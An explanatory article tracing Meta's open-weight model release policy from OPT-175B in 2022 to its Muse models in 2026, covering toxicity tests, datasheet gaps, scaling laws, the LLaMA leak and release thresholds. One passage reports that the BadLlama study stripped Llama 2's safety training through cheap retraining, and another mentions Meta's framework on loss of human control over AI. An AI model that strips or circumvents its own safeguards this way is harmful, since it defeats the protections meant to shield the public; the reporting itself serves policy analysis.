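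To measure toxicity, the team had each model continue 10,000 opening phrases 25 times each. OPT-175B produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM. Zhang and colleagues suspect that unmoderated social media posts in the training data made the model better at both recognising and writing abuse.

Meta also tested OPT-175B in conversation, comparing it with chat models rather than GPT-3. On the prompts labelled "Unsafe", 56.7% of its replies were unsafe, compared with 45.0% for an older model trained on Reddit and 25.0% for BlenderBot 1, which Meta had trained further on selected conversations. On the "Safe" prompts, only 3.3% of OPT-175B's replies were unsafe, compared with 30.0% for the Reddit model.

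### Should Meta have released it anyway?

Zhang and colleagues knew of many ways to reduce toxicity and bias, but used none because their main aim was to replicate GPT-3. There is a good case for this. Researchers who want to know where toxic output comes from need a model without these mitigations, so that they can apply one and measure the difference. GPT-3 had similar faults and was already on sale. The licence also banned production use, and the model card lists real-world deployment as outside the intended uses.

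Zhang and colleagues reported that OPT-175B was prone to toxic language even after fairly innocuous prompts, and that prompts designed to provoke it were "trivial to find". Wanting a faithful replica is a reason to release a model without safety mitigations, but Meta could have offered a safer version as well. BlenderBot's results suggest that further training on selected conversations would have helped, and Zhang and colleagues recommend this for anyone who uses OPT-175B in dialogue.

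The smaller models are a weaker part of Meta's case. The discussion of limitations refers to an extensive evaluation of "all released models", but the paper's bias and toxicity results cover only OPT-175B. The paper has no such results for the smaller models, which anybody could download, while Meta screened people who wanted access to OPT-175B. Smaller models are not less likely to produce abuse just because they are generally less capable.

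On balance, the results seem compatible with releasing the model to researchers who had read them. They provide little evidence about deliberate misuse, because no test measured how much the model would help someone write propaganda or run a scam.

### Gaps in the datasheet

Meta took less care over the datasheet. In the section on the data's contents, Meta says that some documents, such as news articles and Wikipedia descriptions, relate to people. But when asked in the section on data collection whether the dataset relates to people, Meta answers "No". Anyone who answers no can skip the questions that follow, and Meta marks those about notice, consent and withdrawing consent as not applicable.

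Meta may have taken the repeated question to mean data gathered directly from individuals, since it had used existing collections. But the training data included Reddit conversations, in which people often discuss themselves and others. An accurate answer would have been that Meta did not ask these people for consent and gave them no way to withdraw.

The datasheet also includes a question about whether there are tasks for which nobody should use the data, and Meta answers, "None that we are currently aware of." Another question is whether anything about the data could lead to unfair treatment or other harm. Meta doesn't answer it, and says instead that its process "paves a way for building a scalable infrastructure for mining datasets". Yet elsewhere in the same paper, Zhang and colleagues name the Reddit data as a likely cause of the model's stereotypes and toxic language and call for more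 scrutiny of the training data, a warning that a developer who read only the datasheet would miss.

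## How Meta's release policy changed from 2022 to 2026

Meta reused OPT-175B's access rules for its next general-purpose language model, LLaMA, and then dropped them. From July 2023 it let companies as well as researchers use its models, but it disclosed less about the training data. In 2026 it began keeping its most capable models private while releasing the weights of weaker ones.

| Release | Who may download | Commercial use | Training data | Training process | Safety work before release |
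|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B (May 2022) | Approved researchers | No | List of sources, datasheet | Paper, code, logbook | Bias and toxicity tests |
| LLaMA (February 2023) | Approved researchers | No | List of sources with proportions | Paper | Bias and toxicity tests |
| Llama 2 (July 2023) | Anyone who accepts the licence | Yes, except for the largest companies | "Publicly available" sources, no list | Detailed paper | Safety training and attack tests for the chat versions |
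| Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | As for Llama 2 | As for Llama 2 | Broad subject categories | Very detailed paper | As for Llama 2, plus tests of help with weapons and hacking |
| Llama 4 (April 2025) | As for Llama 2, but not EU residents or companies | As for Llama 2 | Broad description, including posts by Meta's users | Blog post and model card | Safety training and attack tests |
| Muse Spark (April 2026) | Nobody outside Meta | Private API trial | No list in the announcement | Outline in the announcement | Data filtering, safety training, outside tests |
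| Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | The public | Limited | Nothing in the announcement | Nothing in the announcement | Extra safety training, release threshold |

### BlenderBot 3 and Galactica

Meta put the chatbot BlenderBot 3 online in the United States on 5 August 2022. It was a version of OPT-175B that could search the web and remember earlier conversations, and Meta's researchers had trained it further on dialogue, as Zhang and colleagues recommended. Anyone could download the versions with 3 billion and 30 billion parameters, but the largest again required a request form. Users soon got the chatbot to repeat antisemitic conspiracy theories and to insist that Donald Trump was still president. These replies led to embarrassing headlines, although Meta reported that users had flagged only 0.11% of messages as inappropriate, or fewer than 300 of the 260,000 covered by the feedback.

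Meta released Galactica, a model with up to 120 billion parameters trained on scientific papers and reference works, on 15 November 2022. Meta closed the public demo after three days because it produced convincing articles with invented facts and citations. Anyone could still download the weights for noncommercial use, without the screening that professors had to pass to get OPT-175B. Meta therefore does not seem to have had a single release policy in 2022.

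### Why OPT-175B soon fell behind

Meta copied GPT-3's size and training schedule. It trained OPT-175B on 300 billion tokens, or about 1.7 per parameter. On 29 March 2022, almost twelve weeks after the run ended, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which recommends roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues had trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text to find the best use of a fixed computing budget. They concluded that developers should increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much computing as DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher. Chinchilla beat both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tasks.

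The usual estimate of training computation is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For OPT-175B this gives 3.15 × 10²³ operations. (Meta's own total of 4.30 × 10²³ is higher, probably because it includes calculations that the software repeated to save memory.) With 20 tokens per parameter, D = 20N and C = 120N², so the same budget would have paid for:

- N = √(3.15 × 10²³ ÷ 120) = about 51 billion parameters
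- D = 20 × 51 billion = about 1 trillion tokens

OPT-175B's design was out of date before anyone could apply for access to the model. A current design would have needed a smaller model and far more text than the 180 billion tokens in OPT's training data. The team could not have known this in advance, and a faithful copy of GPT-3 had to use the same training schedule.

Chinchilla's ratio gives the best model for a given amount of training computation. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) also wanted models that took less computation to run, so in *LLaMA* they trained small models for longer. LLaMA-65B was trained on about 22 tokens per parameter and LLaMA-13B on about 77. The 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on most tests, with about a quarter of OPT-175B's training computation by the formula above. It could also run on a single V100 processor, whereas Meta recommended 16 for OPT-175B.

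### LLaMA's gate and the leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Researchers applied for the weights, and Meta decided case by case. Unlike with OPT, researchers had to apply for the small models too.

About a week after LLaMA's release, someone posted a link to its weights on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly. Meta asked websites to take them down. The apparent posting of OPT-175B's weights drew no such attention, probably in large part because that model needed much more hardware to run. Volunteers had the smallest LLaMA model running on laptops within days, and a Stanford group retrained it to follow instructions for less than $600.

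On 6 June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They said Meta should have expected LLaMA to spread, given the "seemingly minimal protections" in its release, and asked what risk assessments the company had made. They also compared LLaMA, which wrote a note impersonating someone's son and begging for money when asked, with ChatGPT, which refused.

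That comparison shows what LLaMA lacked, but it isn't evidence that fraudsters had used the model. The senators' criticism of Meta's access restrictions was better supported, because Meta had sent the same files to many people and only one of them had to share the files for the restrictions to fail.

### Did OPT lead to Llama?

Meta carried its release policy over from OPT to LLaMA. The LLaMA announcement repeats, nearly word for word, the OPT announcement's sentences about the purpose of the noncommercial licence and which organisations could apply for access. It also repeats the argument that restricted access holds back research.

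The technical connection is much weaker. A mostly Paris-based group built LLaMA, and only one of its 14 authors, Naman Goyal, had been among OPT's 19. Touvron and colleagues credit GPT-3, Google's PaLM and EleutherAI's work for their main architectural changes, and Chinchilla for inspiring their training approach. They mention OPT as one of several open models that could not compete with the best closed ones. Guillaume Lample, a senior member of the team, announced on Twitter that LLaMA-13B outperformed "OPT and GPT-3 175B on most benchmarks".

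Touvron and colleagues used OPT's training records to compare carbon emissions rather than to guide engineering. They took OPT-175B's training time of 34 days from Meta's logs, then calculated what each model would have emitted in the same data centre, which removes the effect of differences in local electricity. OPT-175B came to 137 tons and LLaMA-65B to 173. They also reported about 1,015 tons for developing all the LLaMA models, a more candid disclosure than OPT's headline figure.

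OPT's code and staff had more influence elsewhere in Meta. Galactica's developers trained their model with metaseq, OPT's codebase, and eight of the nine are listed as authors of Llama 2, along with four of OPT's authors. OPT is therefore connected to the later Llama models at least as much through people and shared tools as through the model itself. Meta might well have built LLaMA without OPT, but it is harder to say whether it would have released LLaMA on the same terms.

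### Companies get access

Meta dropped the screening and the commercial ban with Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, less than five months after LLaMA. Anyone could get the weights by accepting the licence. Companies could use them free of charge, but those with more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out had to ask Meta for permission. The licence also banned a list of harmful uses, and developers could not use Llama 2's output to improve rival language models. Because of these conditions, Llama 2 was not open source, although Meta called it that.

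Meta did much more safety work on Llama 2 than it had on OPT. It trained the chat versions to refuse harmful requests, and more than 350 people tested them by trying to provoke bad behaviour. But Meta also released the base models without this safety training, and it was easy to undo in the chat versions. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) describes removing it from the 13-billion-parameter chat model for less than $200 while preserving the model's general abilities.

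On 23 July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1, including a 405-billion-parameter model that it considered competitive with the best closed ones. It had trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 39 per parameter. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 training interruptions, 47 of them planned, and traces about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. These figures are more systematic than OPT's logbook, but a table of causes can't show engineers' mistaken theories or failed remedies as daily notes can.

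The Llama team also tested whether the model would help people do harm, which OPT's developers had not done. In one experiment, 62 Meta employees attempted hacking challenges with and without the model, and the team found no significant improvement when they used it.

On the same day, Zuckerberg published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. It argued mostly from the needs of companies, including Meta, whereas the OPT announcement had argued mostly from the needs of researchers. He wrote that developers want to adapt models, keep their data private and avoid depending on one supplier. Meta had been forced to accept Apple's rules for its phone apps, and it wanted an ecosystem that no competitor could close to it. He added that Meta could afford to give models away because, unlike its rivals, it did not make its money by selling access to them.

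On safety, Zuckerberg argued that many people can inspect an open model, and that large institutions with more computing power can keep small malicious groups in check. He also argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, because its spies could steal them. The argument about computing power is the weakest, because having more of it doesn't always let defenders win. A well-funded laboratory may take months to develop a defence against a pathogen that a small group has made. According to Fortune (2026), Llama gave Meta influence over the wider industry, while competitors earned more by selling access.

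### Less information about training

The LLaMA paper listed seven groups of training data and the share of each, from web pages (most of the total) to questions and answers from Stack Exchange. The Llama 2 paper has no such list. For Llama 3.1, Meta described the mix only by subject, for example 17% computer code. It published no full research paper with Llama 4 in April 2025, and again described the data only broadly, as public and licensed material plus public posts from Facebook and Instagram and people's conversations with Meta's AI assistant. Writers had begun suing Meta over the use of their books in July 2023, which gave the company a reason to disclose less.

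Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 yes-or-no questions on topics including data, labour, computing, risks and use. Its creators include Percy Liang and Rishi Bommasani, who had proposed a review board after OPT's release. Meta scored 54 with Llama 2 in October 2023, the highest of ten companies, and 60 in May 2024. In December 2025 it scored 31, below the average of about 40.

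The researchers revised many of the questions for 2025, so the 29-point drop overstates or understates the change by an unknown amount. Those revisions are less likely to explain Meta's fall from first place to below average. The researchers never scored OPT-175B, which came out before the index existed. It would probably have scored well for disclosure about training and poorly for what happened after release, because Meta published little about who received the model and how they used it.

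### Muse

Zuckerberg warned in July 2025 that Meta might open-source less. According to Fortune (2025), he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open-source". He had already taken a similar position in April 2024, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop opening its models if their abilities made releasing them openly irresponsible.

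Meta was then rebuilding its AI work around a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang. It released the unit's first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 without open weights. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) says that people could use the model in Meta's app and on its website, and that selected users could try a private API. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from the company's earlier strategy. Meta said in its newsroom that it hoped to open later versions.

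Meta opened a smaller model first. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) describes Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card. Meta released its weights in August under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows any use, including commercial use. Those terms are less restrictive than the terms for OPT or any Llama model.

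Zuckerberg published a 14-page essay at the same time, titled "The Future is for Everyone" according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. The main concern had shifted from research access in 2022 to the concentration of power. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reports the argument that everyone will be worse off if a few people, companies, governments or AI itself control superintelligence. Zuckerberg was also concerned about competition with China. Chinese companies led in open-weight models by then, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026), and he wanted US policy to change so that American companies could catch up.

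Meta's next releases did not follow the essay very closely. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September without deciding whether to open it. On 12 October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced the company's most capable models, available through its API and coding product. Three days later, Meta released the weights of a weaker model, Muse Spark Open.

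Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta says the model runs on two Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory. At OPT's two bytes per parameter, the weights would need 1.6 terabytes, so running it this way must involve compression of the kind that researchers had tried on OPT-175B.

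The licence has "limited commercial terms", under which many developers, but evidently not all, can use the model for free. The download may also be gated. Mixpeek, which sells search software, describes it that way on Hugging Face, though gating can mean as little as having to accept the terms and share contact details.

*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) cites Bloomberg for Wang's explanation that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives. The security reason is easy to understand, because Meta can't recall released weights or monitor how people use them. The performance reason is puzzling, unless Wang meant Meta's lead over competitors.

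Money probably matters too. In 2024, Zuckerberg could say that giving models away did not reduce Meta's sales. Meta now sells access, and on 9 November it launched Muse Ember through its API at 10 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) promotes it mainly on price and efficiency. If Meta keeps this model's weights private too, danger is unlikely to be the main reason.

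Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, points to an incentive in European law. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties if they do not pose systemic risks. This incentive fits Glimmer better than Muse Spark Open, because a licence with commercial restrictions does not qualify under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines.

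### Meta's release threshold

In 2022, Meta named no test result that would have stopped it from releasing OPT-175B. By 2026 it had written rules. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April, covers catastrophic risks in three areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of human control over AI. The process works roughly as follows:

1. Staff and outside experts describe ways in which an AI model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping a small group with little skill to make a known weapon.
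2. Meta tests the model, usually before adding safeguards, and rates its risk as moderate or lower, high, or critical. The rating is high if releasing the model could "substantially contribute" to one of these scenarios.
3. Meta may release a high-risk model only if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower. For a critical one, it must also keep the risks of further development within acceptable levels.
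4. The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk makes the decision, and Meta publishes a report on the tests.

The new standard is stricter in one way than Meta's earlier Frontier AI Framework, which tested whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model can contribute a great deal to a catastrophe without being the only way to cause it. But the earlier framework said plainly that Meta would stop developing a critical-risk model if it could not reduce the danger, while the new one lets work continue if Meta judges the risks acceptable.

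Meta's safety assessment of a model depends partly on how the model is released. Meta found Muse Spark safe "given its deployment context", which included safeguards on Meta's own servers. Someone running a private copy of the weights could leave those safeguards out. Meta therefore gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training, and said that the model met the release thresholds of what it now called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. In the announcement, Meta reported strong safeguards but not how well they withstand deliberate retraining, the method Gade and colleagues used to defeat Llama 2's safeguards. Meta also released the weights before publishing the full evaluation report, which it promised "soon".

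Another problem is that Wang, as chief AI officer, is responsible for both building the models and approving their release. Zuckerberg proposed a check on this in August. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta's independent board will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models meet them. Liang and colleagues had wanted outsiders to help decide who could use OPT-175B. A board with these powers would address the earlier and more important decision of whether to release the weights at all.
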